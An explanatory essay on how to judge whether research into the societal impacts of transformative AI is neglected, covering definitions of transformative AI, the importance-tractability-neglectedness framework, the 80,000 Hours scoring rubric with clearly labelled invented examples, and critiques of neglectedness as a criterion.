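# Is research on the societal impacts of transformative AI neglected? How to assess the neglectedness of a research area

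## What impacts research is, and what it means to call it neglected

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Research on its societal impacts (impacts research) is the study of how such AI would affect economies, institutions and the distribution of power, and of how people could prepare. People in the field often call it neglected. Funders and researchers may rely on that description when choosing a subject, so it matters what "neglected" means. It can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

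### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. The more familiar term "artificial general intelligence" describes the technology instead, usually a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) draws this contrast for economists. AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. Specialised systems might transform an economy even if none of them matched a human mind. If a system did match one, it might still change little for years because firms were slow to reorganise around it.

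A comparison with the industrial revolution still leaves much open, and other writers have set the bar elsewhere or nowhere in particular. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, went back to the history of technology for something firmer. What transformative changes have in common, they argue, is that they are practically irreversible: no group, however motivated, has the will, knowledge and resources to undo them. Electricity qualifies, since removing it now would cripple health care and trade and cost a catastrophic number of lives. Changes of this kind then differ in breadth (how many parts of life they touch) and in extremity (how large they are), which gives three levels:

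- Narrowly transformative AI changes a single domain for good. Drone swarms might alter warfare as nuclear weapons did.
- Transformative AI, the middle level, reaches most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Software that people operate in ordinary language could have this effect.
- Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Systems that between them could do most economically relevant tasks are the obvious candidate.

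The term "transformative AI" can be confusing because it refers to different levels of impact. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it for AI with an impact on the scale of electricity, while Karnofsky's definition and the one at the head of this section correspond to their "radical" level, which is on the scale of the industrial revolution. The choice of level affects how neglected the field looks, because a good deal of ordinary research on AI in the workplace counts at the electricity level, but most of it doesn't at the radical level.

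Economists have proposed numerical thresholds for transformative AI. A 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues mentions one proposal, growth in real output of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the industrial-age average. Their finished agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), instead uses total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who writes on technology and innovation, the agenda requires total factor productivity to grow at three to five times its historical average rate or faster. The two thresholds measure different things, but the later one is easier to reach.

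### The questions researchers ask

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) reviews a wide literature on AI and society and sorts the possible lasting effects into five areas: science, cooperation, power, epistemics and values. The economy is relevant to all five areas and has its own literature. Much of the recent work on the economy comes from a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American network of economists, held at Stanford in September 2025. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) summarises the conference's sixteen papers.

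In science, AI could make researchers more productive, free other workers to become researchers, enlarge research budgets through economic growth, or do the research itself. Clarke and Whittlestone expect the most dramatic effects from the last of these, because software copies easily and runs at all hours. They ask what kind and level of capability it would take to automate a large part of the work in each field. Ben Jones argues in the NBER volume that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and the pace at which people adopt new things would hold discovery back.

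Clarke and Whittlestone also include failures of cooperation under the heading of cooperation. AI might help states translate, negotiate and make credible commitments, but it might also lead them into wars that nobody chose. Suppose two countries automate their border patrols and the systems begin to fire on one another by mistake. When would such an error escalate, and which military decisions should governments therefore not leave to machines?

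The economist Friedrich Hayek held that central planners fail because the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among shopkeepers, carpenters and farmers, and much of it is never written down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in the NBER volume that AI can extract and process such local knowledge at scale, which could make central direction more efficient than a market. If so, one question about power is who controls the AI and what could stop them from turning economic control into political control.

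Philosophers use the word "epistemics" for how a society produces, spreads and judges information. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet built a formal model of one way AI could damage this process. If an AI system passes on every finding perfectly, the people who produce findings gain less from them, so they produce fewer, and the system has less and less new information to pass on. The question for research is who would then pay for original reporting and investigation.

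Values are the hardest area to turn into a research project. Competition has often overridden what people wanted. Japan's rulers, for example, all but eliminated firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns and kept their social order for more than two centuries, but took the weapons up again after 1853 to resist Western colonisation. AI might reduce competitive pressure by making agreements easier to keep, or it might increase it. Researchers could ask which institutions could stop competition between AI-using states and firms from pushing societies into a future few of their members would choose.

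One economic impact could be on public budgets. In Restrepo's model in the NBER volume, labour's share of income approaches zero in the long run, even though people keep some economic role. If this happened, governments that now rely largely on taxes on wages would need another source of revenue, and pensions and health insurance that depend on having a job would need another basis. What should replace these arrangements, and how early would a government have to begin?

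Nobody can answer these questions by observation yet, so researchers use models, historical analogies and scenarios. Their results hold only if the kind of AI they assume arrives. Progress is therefore harder to recognise than in a field where experiments settle disputes, which matters when a funder asks what more research would achieve.

### Neighbouring fields

Technical safety research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Even if it succeeded completely, most of the questions above would remain, because a perfectly obedient system can still put its owner's competitors out of business or help a government watch its critics. Counting technical safety researchers also doesn't show how many people study societal impacts.

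Impacts research still overlaps with safety research in places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include safety risks among the nine "grand challenges" of their 2025 agenda, and their 2024 draft explains why economists have something to add: the first developer to build transformative AI keeps much of the benefit while everyone shares the danger, which is a textbook externality. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses models of economic growth to examine how much the world should invest in safety and alignment. Because it applies the methods of impacts research to a question of safety policy, anyone measuring the size of the field has to decide whether to count it as impacts research or safety research.

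Research on AI already in use relies on different evidence from research on transformative AI. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, took more than 18,000 work tasks and estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could significantly affect at least half the tasks in 19 percent of American jobs. The organisers of the NBER conference instead asked contributors to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center" and think through the consequences for their own specialty. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has used that phrase to mean millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

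Yet studies of the future can use present-day data. Manning and Aguirre, in the same volume, examined which American workers face the highest risk from AI. They found that many highly exposed workers could adapt well, but that 7.2 million, concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs, combine high exposure with little capacity to adjust. Some studies cover both existing AI and its possible future impacts. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* compares its scenarios with earlier forecasts, including one of about 1.5 percentage points of annual labour-productivity growth. Its extreme scenario, with GDP 32 percent higher by 2030, lies far outside those forecasts. A reader could classify the milder forecasts as economics of existing AI and the extreme scenario as impacts research.

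Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale developments and choices matter most for the long-term future. It covers more than AI, and may compare AI with engineered pandemics or nuclear war, but it ignores effects that fade. Redesigning unemployment insurance for a decade of rapid automation is therefore impacts research but not macrostrategy. Clarke and Whittlestone's survey is both, because it covers only effects of AI that future generations would still feel, on a scale of about a century or more. Examples are human extinction, a lasting global catastrophe, or a totalitarian government that AI helps keep in power indefinitely.

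### Three meanings of "neglected"

In its weakest sense, "neglected" means that few resources go to an area. Anyone can check this by counting papers, people or money, once they have decided what the area includes. Some writers prefer the term "crowdedness", meaning the resources already going to a problem, because it doesn't imply criticism.

In everyday speech, calling an area "neglected" is a complaint that it gets too few resources for its importance, meaning how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Growiec and Prettner make this kind of claim when they call current work on AI safety and alignment "insufficient relative to the scale and urgency of the risks". They base it on a result that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial spending if it is bad enough. A headcount alone can't establish such a claim, because the claim also depends on what is at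 stake and how much effort that would warrant. People who agree on the count can disagree on both.

The third possible meaning of "neglected" is that the next dollar, or the next researcher, would do an unusual amount of good in the area. This marginal return can differ greatly from the average return, which is the good done so far divided by everything spent so far. Suppose the first million dollars in a small field produces ten useful results, the second million four and the third one. The average is five results per million, but a donor giving a fourth million should expect one at most, if the pattern holds. The marginal return can also be higher than the average. If the first million pays for a data set that produces nothing until a second million pays people to analyse it, the average return after the first million is zero and the marginal return is excellent.

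The search for a scurvy cure is neglected in only one of the three senses. Scurvy killed large numbers of sailors until people learned that fresh fruit prevented it, and vitamin C now cures it cheaply. The search is neglected in size, because very little money goes into it today. It is not neglected in proportion to the problem, because a cure exists and what remains is getting food and vitamins to the few people who lack them. It is also not neglected at the margin, because another laboratory would spend its grant looking for a cure we already have. This low marginal return is compatible with a high average return, which must be enormous across all the work ever done on scurvy.

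A field may be small because others have overlooked it, because they have finished it, or because nobody knows how to make progress on it. Only the first is a reason to give it more money. Even when a field receives far too little money for its importance, the next grant may achieve nothing if nobody qualified is currently available to take it.

Calls for more impacts research seldom distinguish these meanings. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone described AI effects as large as electricity's as "a neglected topic" in discussions of AI's societal impact, which means at least that people were discussing other things. Brynjolfsson opened the Stanford conference by telling economists to give AI radically more attention, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers have since signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which calls for deeper research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues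 argue that understanding of AI's effects lags behind AI itself. They may well be right, but even a large, well-funded field would lag if the technology moved fast enough, so the lag does not show that the field is small. These authors' agreement is a good reason to investigate whether the area is neglected, but many of them work in it and would benefit from its growth, so their agreement does not settle the question.

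An assessor first estimates the value of extra effort, usually from importance, tractability and neglectedness together. Next, they define the field, count its papers, people and money, and compare the totals with what is at stake. They then ask why the field is as small as it is, and finally decide which projects to fund.

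## Estimating what extra effort is worth: importance, tractability and neglectedness

The ITN framework combines importance, tractability and neglectedness. It comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the uses of money and time that do the most good. By about 2012, GiveWell, a charity evaluator in that movement, suspected that donors think least carefully about their most important choice, which cause to support. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2013) argued that donors should look for causes with unusually little philanthropic money and activity relative to the importance and tractability of the problem.

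Karnofsky was therefore looking for neglect in proportion to what is at stake. His description leaves open how to compare a huge, crowded problem with a smaller one that hardly anyone works on. According to the EA Forum entry *ITN framework*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a formula for this in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours builds a scoring system on that formula in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, using the words "scale" and "solvability" for importance and tractability.

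### The formula

Cotton-Barratt defined each factor as a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal return. The percentage of the problem solved cancels because it is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability. The percentage increase in resources cancels because it is the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness. The same formula works for people if "extra researcher" replaces "extra dollar".

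Neglectedness in this formula is 1 divided by current resources. If a field already has R dollars, one more dollar increases its resources by a fraction 1/R, which is one ten-millionth for a field with $10 million and one billionth for a field with $1 billion.

Suppose that solving 1 percent of a problem would give people 1,000 extra years of healthy life, that a 1 percent increase in resources would solve 0.2 percent of it, and that the field has $5 million. A 1 percent increase costs $50,000 and gives people 200 healthy years, so each year costs $250. The formula gives the same cost per year for a single extra dollar.

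The units cancel only if tractability is defined numerically. 80,000 Hours at first scored it by qualitative judgement, but in 2017 redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve (*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*).

Critics often object that the framework takes diminishing returns for granted, meaning that each extra dollar does less than the one before. *Responding to Various Criticisms of the ITN Framework* (2025), a draft on the EA Forum, replies that the formula is just the chain rule of calculus. Write G for good done, P for the share of the problem solved and R for resources. Then

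dG/dR = dG/dP × dP/dR,

and anyone may multiply and divide the right-hand side by R without changing it. The result is importance, times the share solved per proportional increase in R, times 1/R. This holds whatever the pattern of returns.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that neglectedness is informative. Suppose every $1 million solves 1 percent of a problem, however much others have already spent. When the field has $10 million, a 10 percent increase costs $1 million and solves 1 percent. When it has $50 million, a 10 percent increase costs $5 million and solves 5 percent. In the larger field, neglectedness is a fifth as high and tractability is five times as high, so the next dollar does the same good in both cases. When returns are constant, a donor learns nothing about the value of the next dollar from knowing that a field is small.

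For this reason, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how existing work changes the cost-effectiveness of additional work. According to the EA Forum entry, the original version suits diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones, while theirs also covers constant and increasing returns.

### Logarithmic returns

Suppose progress on a problem equals k·ln(R), where R is the field's funding in dollars, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a constant that differs between problems. The next dollar then yields k/R, the slope of this curve. A dollar added to a $10 million field therefore produces ten times as much progress as a dollar added to a $100 million field with the same k.

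Larger steps follow the same rule. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds k·ln(20 million) − k·ln(10 million) in progress, which is k·ln(2), or about 0.69k. Going from $100 million to $200 million adds the same amount but costs ten times as much.

Doubling the budget therefore solves the same share of the problem whatever the starting budget. Tractability is then a fixed property of the problem, and crowding affects the value of extra effort only through the factor 1/R. Logarithmic returns are the case in which the three factors can be fully separated.

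The formula describes, at best, a middle range of spending. It cannot describe the first dollar, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It also fails at very high spending, because the logarithm keeps growing, although no one can solve more than 100 percent of a problem.

The general argument for diminishing returns is that people take the best opportunities first. Feng's 2026 restatement describes this with a concave curve, which flattens as resources grow. A logarithm is only one of many concave curves. 80,000 Hours considers it the most likely shape on theoretical and empirical grounds, but allows that returns might increase at very small scales.

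The theoretical argument for logarithmic returns assumes that we know very little about how much a research question will cost to answer. Suppose the cost is somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion, and nobody knows which order of magnitude is right. There is then a one-in-three chance that the answer arrives between $1 million and $10 million, and the same chance for $10 million to $100 million and for $100 million to $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount to the chance of success, so the curve is logarithmic. A field with many such questions would follow this curve fairly smoothly. The argument depends on the uncertainty being this wide. If experts knew that the answer would cost between $40 million and $60 million, the curve would be flat up to $40 million, steep up to $60 million, and flat after that.

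The best-known data come from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes roughly 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year and doublings arrive at a steady rate, progress measured in doublings rises with the logarithm of total effort.

If one counts transistors, the same history shows increasing returns, because the number that each researcher adds in a year has grown about 58,000-fold. The choice between the two measures depends on what people value. Impacts research has no natural unit, so nobody can say what would count as twice as much understanding of how AI affects political power. The evidence supports diminishing returns in general better than it supports a logarithmic curve in particular, and anyone who applies that curve to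 impacts research is borrowing it from other fields.

The argument that easy opportunities are taken first applies to everything a field has ever spent, but most assessors use annual spending for R because it is easier to find. A field that has had $10 million a year for two decades has probably answered more of its easy questions than one that reached $10 million last year.

### The 80,000 Hours rubric

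Problems differ so much in size and funding that 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold increase. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, an assessor can add the three scores instead of multiplying the ratios. The table gives part of the rubric. Importance scores go up to 16 and can be based on extra world output, years of healthy life or reductions in the risk of human extinction.

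| Score | Importance: value of solving the whole problem, in extra world output per year | Tractability: share solved by doubling direct effort | Neglectedness: direct spending per year, or full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $10 trillion | | $100,000 or less, or one person at most |
| 10 | $1 trillion | | $1 million, or 10 people |
| 8 | $100 billion | 100% | $10 million, or 100 people |
| 6 | $10 billion | 10% | $100 million, or 1,000 people |
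| 4 | $1 billion | 1% | $1 billion, or 10,000 people |
| 2 | $100 million | 0.1% | $10 billion, or 100,000 people |
| 0 | $10 million | 0.01% | $100 billion, or 1 million people |

A high neglectedness score means a field has few resources. If money and staff give different scores, the assessor uses the lower one, because it reflects the larger share of the resources. For example, a problem with 1,000 staff and $1 billion a year scores 4 rather than 6.

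80,000 Hours is reluctant to give very high scores for neglectedness, because even an obscure problem usually attracts someone, and an assessor may not have heard of them. Unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, the organisation assumes that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem, which caps the score at 10. This minimum also avoids the case where R is zero. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay from the EA Forum, points out that tractability is then undefined, because no percentage increase can get a field started from nothing.

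The neglectedness score includes only direct effort, though indirect effort can be much larger. Few institutes study how to prevent the causes of ageing, for example, but much general biomedical research helps, and 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on ageing has probably come from that research. Since nobody can measure indirect effort well, the assessor accounts for it by lowering the tractability score. If people in neighbouring fields have already tried the promising ideas, doubling the small direct effort will solve less.

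Using a doubling of resources to measure tractability slightly understates the value of the next dollar. A reader of *Against neglectedness* illustrates this with a village where each person has received $2,000. Raising this to $4,000 would add 5 units of well-being, which suggests that the next $1,000 would add 2.5. It would actually add 3, because the earlier dollars do more good than the later ones. If returns are logarithmic, the average dollar in a doubling does 0.69 times as much good as the first, and correcting for this would add about 0.3 points to a score. That is too little to matter, since 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap is at least four points.

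### Scoring an invented field

Imagine a field that studies how governments could keep paying for schools, hospitals and pensions if automation destroyed most of their revenue from wage taxes. Every figure below is made up.

An assessor begins with importance. Suppose a badly managed loss of revenue would cost the world $1 trillion a year in output, and the chance of such a loss is 10 percent. The expected value of solving the problem is then $100 billion a year, which scores 8. The assessor has to multiply by the 10 percent before looking up the score, because solving the problem brings a benefit only if the problem would otherwise occur.

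For tractability, suppose that doubling the field would create a 10 percent chance that governments adopt a plan that prevents a tenth of the damage. The expected share of the problem solved is then 1 percent, which gives a score of 4. The score might have been higher if thousands of economists had not already studied taxes on land, consumption and capital for other reasons. This indirect effort has probably already produced many of the obvious ideas.

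Thirty economists each spend a third of their time on the subject, or 10 full-time equivalents in total, and the work costs $2 million a year. Ten full-time equivalents give a neglectedness score of 10. Two million dollars falls between the entries for $1 million and $10 million, and its exact score is 10 − 2·log₁₀(2), or 9.4. The lower score counts, so neglectedness is 9.4 and the total is 21.4.

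One can check the total in dollars. Doubling the field would cost $2 million a year and bring an expected benefit of 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. That is $500 of expected benefit for every dollar spent.

Hardly anything returns $500 per dollar, so a sensible donor would doubt the inputs. The spending figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The 10 percent chance of a revenue collapse and the 1 percent share solved could each be ten times too high. If both were, the total would drop to 17.4 and the return to $5 per dollar. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on the absolute figures and uses the scores to compare problems.

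For comparison, suppose that ending tax evasion would be worth $1 trillion a year (10 points), that doubling research on it would solve 1 percent of the problem (4 points), and that the field spends $200 million a year (5.4 points), for a total of 19.4. The invented field scores two points higher because it has a hundredth of the money, even though its problem is ten times smaller. Two points is nominally a factor of ten, but under 80,000 Hours' own rule it is still a close call.

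### Counting one fact several times

The most practical complaint about the framework is that an assessor can count the same fact under all three headings, so that the case for a field rests largely on one observation. If nobody works on a problem, it scores well on neglectedness, but it may also score well on importance because none of it has been solved, and on tractability because nobody has tried the easy ideas yet.

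80,000 Hours accepts that this happens when people use the framework informally. In its popular guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, the organisation asks how easy it would be to make progress, and an assessor who knows that a field is empty will naturally answer "quite easy".

The remedy is to judge each factor while holding the others fixed. For importance, the assessor can ask how bad the problem would be if nobody were working on it. For tractability, they can compare the field with others that have equally few resources. The numerical definition also helps, because it is based on a doubling of resources. In the invented field, a doubling buys only $2 million of work, and if returns are logarithmic, 1/R already accounts fully for the small budget. Also raising tractability from 4 to 6 because the field is young would overstate the return tenfold.

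A specific opportunity belongs under tractability because it is a fact about the problem. For example, a treasury might have just released tax records that would answer one of the field's main questions. An opportunity counts as specific if the assessor could not have written the same sentence about every small field.

### Neglectedness as evidence about tractability

A more fundamental objection is that neglectedness should not be a separate factor. Donors want to know what the next dollar will achieve. If tractability means the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, rather than per percentage increase in spending, then importance times tractability already gives the answer. Others' spending is then one piece of evidence about tractability, alongside factors such as political opposition and data quality. *Against neglectedness* makes the related argument that the terms that cancel in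 the formula could be anything, even the number of dragons in Westeros.

Some donors can estimate the return directly. The development economist Lant Pritchett did this for economics as a whole. He estimated that the world had about 40,000 economists, each costing about $150,000 a year, for a total of $6 billion a year and $300 billion over the fifty years to 2010. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion of additional output. On these figures, the profession paid for itself if it made that one change about 2 percentage points more likely. The calculation does not depend on how crowded economics was. But it gives the average return on fifty years of work, and a donor deciding whether to fund one more economist needs the marginal return.

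Critics also worry that people reject ideas by saying the area isn't neglected, without checking what is still undone within it. Karnofsky (2013), in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, gave a good counterexample within months of proposing the criteria. Malaria control already had a relatively large amount of money, but he thought that even its well-funded parts, such as handing out insecticide-treated bed nets, could offer extremely strong returns to further giving.

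Defenders reply that the separate ratios are easier to estimate than their product. Few people could say what another $1,000 would achieve in impacts research. They might be able to estimate roughly what doubling the number of researchers would achieve, and they can look up or count how many there are now. *Strategic Cause Selection*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), likewise describes the criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness.

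Another defence is that in a crowded field, somebody else might soon have done the work that a donor pays for, so the donor's money changes little. *Against neglectedness* replies that the chance of this depends on how much of the useful work others have covered, not on how many people are in the field. A newcomer to a large field that has covered a third of its questions is harder to replace than a newcomer to a tiny field that has covered half. This seems right, although it is much easier to count the people in a field than to estimate the share of the work they have covered.

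The objection is strongest when a donor is considering a particular project and can ask who else would fund it and what it would produce. It is weaker when someone must choose which of fifty fields to examine, since nobody can make a direct estimate for each one. Neglectedness is useful for that first selection, but a careful look at actual projects should override it afterwards.

### Problems that pay off only when fully solved

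Some work, such as developing a vaccine, produces nothing of value until it is complete. *Against neglectedness* calls such cases "clustered value problems" and argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to them. Even if people do the easy parts first, someone must still do the hard parts, so every hour of work is equally necessary.

Neglectedness can be a misleading guide to where extra money will do the most good when a project has no benefit until it is fully funded. Suppose a vaccine will cost $100 million to develop and other funders have committed $90 million. Another $10 million completes the funding and delivers the whole benefit. The same sum given to an equally expensive vaccine with only $5 million committed may achieve nothing, even though that project is far more neglected.

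80,000 Hours handles such problems with expected value, so a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem scores the same as a guaranteed 10 percent reduction in it. If nobody knows how much money a solution will take, each dollar adds some chance of reaching it. When that uncertainty spans several powers of ten, the chance of success follows the logarithmic curve as spending grows. Similarly, only the deciding vote in parliament changes a law, but campaigners who can't tell which vote that will be have reason to value them all.

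The reply fails where the finishing point is known, as in the vaccine example. Much of impacts research differs from that example because partial results are useful. A finance ministry can use an estimate of how much revenue the government would lose to automation even if nobody has yet designed a replacement tax. Turning research into policy is more often all-or-nothing. For example, a tax reform that falls two votes short raises no revenue.

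Another objection in the essay is that the framework ignores how fast returns diminish. Building a sound system of global governance involves vastly more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, so a million dollars should use up far less of the easy work on governance. This is true, so problems with equal funding aren't necessarily equally crowded. The framework can account for this through the tractability and importance scores if the assessor considers each problem separately instead of giving them all the same tractability score.

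A new field has set-up costs, so the first money spent on it may achieve little. Šimčikas argued this in a 2020 post, which the EA Forum's *Neglectedness* summarises. The point matters most when a donor is deciding what to fund.

Finally, *Against neglectedness* argues that a few unusual people produce most of the progress on any problem, so the match between person and problem may outweigh all of these considerations. 80,000 Hours similarly says that top performers often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Its rubric adds up to four points for personal fit, which is a factor of 100. That would be enough to reverse the ranking of the two invented fields for an expert on tax evasion.

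### What low funding shows if other funders are rational

Suppose every other funder is well informed, shares your goals and puts money where the next dollar does the most good. If doubling field A does ten times as much good as doubling field B, funders will move money from B to A until the next dollar does equal good in both. With logarithmic returns, this happens when A has ten times as much money as B. Field B then looks neglected, but an extra dollar there does only as much good as one in A. A field with no money is a worse choice than either, because someone would have funded it if its first dollar had been a better use of money. Under these assumptions, low funding is no reason to expect an extra dollar to do more good, and it may be a reason to expect it to do less.

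If an assessor scores importance and tractability separately and two fields come out equal, a smaller budget counts in a field's favour only if the assessor knows as much as the other funders do. When one of the fields has ten times the money, the other funders may have seen something that the assessor missed.

The main reply is that funders have different goals. Governments look after their own citizens, companies seek profit, and future generations have no money to spend. According to 80,000 Hours, if other funders have balanced their spending by their own values, and you care five times as much as they do about the results of one field, then by your values a dollar there does about five times as much good as a dollar elsewhere.

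One reader of *Against neglectedness* observes that people choose between projects within a cause much more rationally than between causes. If this is true of funders, differences in funding between fields are weaker evidence of merit than differences between projects within a field.

Neither reply justifies the simple rule that a small field is a good one. *Neglectedness is not enough*, another post from the same community, sets the condition that something other than low relevance or low tractability must explain the neglect. 80,000 Hours agrees that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the field for bad reasons. One possible bad reason for neglecting impacts research is that its benefits go mostly to people who are not yet taxpayers or voters anywhere. A count of papers or salaries doesn't reveal the reason for neglect, so an assessor has to investigate it separately.

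### Errors that grow when scores are added

Adding three uncertain scores gives a more uncertain total. If each score is typically wrong by two points and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 3.5 points. If all three errors go in the same direction, the total is wrong by six points, a factor of 1,000. This is quite likely when one enthusiastic person assigns all the scores, because someone who finds a field exciting will tend to overestimate the size of its problem and its prospects, and underestimate how much literature already exists.

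Averaging logarithms can produce a further error, which *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* (St Jules, 2020) illustrates with a gamble. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of producing a benefit of 1 billion and a 90 percent chance of producing 1 million. The expected benefit is about 101 million. An assessor who averages the logarithms will get a score that corresponds to only 2 million, which is about 3.4 points too low on the 80,000 Hours scale. This penalises research that will probably achieve little but might achieve a great deal. Assessors can avoid the error by calculating the expected value first and then taking its logarithm, as in the example of the invented field.

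St Jules also shows that multiplying average importance by average tractability can mislead when both depend on the same unknown. One of his examples is the power of future AI systems, which probably affects both how much is at stake and how hard the problem is. Suppose two cases are equally likely. If AI is very powerful, solving some problem is worth 1,000 units and doubling the effort solves 1 percent of it, a gain of 10 units. If AI is less powerful, a solution is worth 10 units and doubling the effort solves 10 percent, a gain of 1 unit. The expected gain is therefore 5.5 units, but multiplying the averages (505 units and 5.5 percent) gives nearly 28, about five times too much. If importance and tractability rose together instead, the same method would give too low a figure.

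The usual reply is that the framework is too imprecise for such corrections to matter. When a reader asked for a real decision that these errors had changed, St Jules could offer only one doubtful score. 80,000 Hours had given health in poor countries 2 points for neglectedness, although annual spending of about $300 billion would put it slightly below zero. He thought that organisations mostly avoid the mistakes and was more concerned about individuals who score a field on their own. He recommends that an assessor write down a range for each factor and check whether a plausible link between the factors would change the ranking. If it wouldn't, the simple sum is good enough. Such a link could change the ranking of the two invented fields, because a single tenfold error would erase the two-point lead.

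## Defining the field and counting its papers

To measure how much impacts research exists, an assessor must decide which questions belong to the field, whether work that helps only indirectly counts, which papers to search, and who or what should sort them. These decisions affect the scores as well as the counts. Most published counts cover technical AI safety, so they are only proxies for the amount of impacts research.

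### Which questions are in

A study of how chatbots changed wages in call centres last year is research on AI and society, but not obviously research on the impacts of transformative AI. One useful test is whether a study would lose its point if AI never became transformative. This test includes Growiec and Prettner's models of how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, but excludes Eloundou and colleagues' estimate of how many work tasks GPT-4 could affect, which would still matter without transformative AI. Manning and Aguirre's study of which workers could adjust to losing their jobs is borderline, because it is useful either way but much more useful if automation is fast. Assessors should record such decisions, since a handful of borderline topics can double the size of a small field.

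### How the boundary changes the scores

Suppose research on the effects of transformative AI costs $10 million a year, and all research on AI and society costs $1 billion. (All figures in this example are made up.) Each tenfold increase in budget takes two points off the neglectedness score, so an assessor who scores the wide field, with its budget 100 times as large, instead of the narrow one has to lower the score from 8 to 4. Changing only the neglectedness score would be a mistake.

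Suppose a full solution in the narrow field would be worth $100 billion a year, which scores 8 for importance. Suppose also that doubling the budget would solve 1 percent of the problem, which scores 4 for tractability. The total is 20. Another $10 million would bring $1 billion in benefits, or $100 per dollar.

The wide problem contains the narrow one and many others, so solving all of it is worth more, say $1 trillion, and importance rises to 10. 80,000 Hours defines tractability by the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve, and doubling them now takes another $1 billion. If that money does as much good per dollar as before, it produces $100 billion in benefits. This is 10 percent of the value of solving the wide problem, so tractability rises to 6 and the total is 20 again. Widening the boundary has changed all three scores but not the value of the next dollar.

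| What the assessor scores | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Total | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow field | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 | $100 |
| Wide field, if money does equal good throughout | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | $100 |
| Wide field, if money does less good elsewhere in it | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 | $10 |
| Mistake: wide budget, other scores from the narrow field | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | $1 |
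| Mistake: wide importance, other scores from the narrow field | 10 | 4 | 8 | 22 | $1,000 |

A total of 18 is correct for a donation spread evenly over a wide field in which most work is less productive than the narrow part. A donor who can pick out the narrow part still gets $100 per dollar, so the lower score is no reason to avoid that part.

Anyone who wants more money for impacts research will be tempted to make the mistake in the last row, which is to compare everything transformative AI might do to the world with the budget of a few research centres. If $10 million solves only 1 percent of the narrow problem, it can't also solve 1 percent of a problem ten times as large.

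Comparisons between fields need boundaries of similar width for the same reason. 80,000 Hours compares about $300 billion of annual spending on global health with less than $100 million on factory farming, and concludes that factory farming is over 1,000 times more neglected. But global health includes hundreds of diseases, and the ratio would be far smaller for many of them. At the other extreme, somebody could define a field as the effects of transformative AI on Belgian notaries and call it perfectly neglected because nobody works on it, even though its importance would be tiny.

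### Problems or solutions

In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023) propose defining a field by solution rather than by problem. They say that hundreds of millions of dollars a year go into preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction of that pays for ways to reduce the harm afterwards, such as growing food without sunlight. A donor who dismissed the whole subject as crowded would overlook this work.

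They admit that solutions are harder to list than problems, and that nobody can list the ones people haven't thought of yet. They also note that a solution's neglectedness is no longer easy to combine with the importance and tractability of the problem. Scoring all three factors for the solution, as in the table above, would address this.

A narrow category also makes it easy to overlook funders. Linsefors and Amber Dawn gave rainforest protection as an example of a neglected way to fight climate change. A reader replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as such natural solutions.

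Another reader gave a reason to distrust narrow categories even when the count is right. He was applying to a start-up that makes sensors from aptamers, which are molecules that bind to a chosen target. The company had almost no competitors among makers of aptamer sensors, but many among companies that sell laboratory tests, because customers don't care what is inside a test. Few people may be working on an unusual solution because the usual ones work better.

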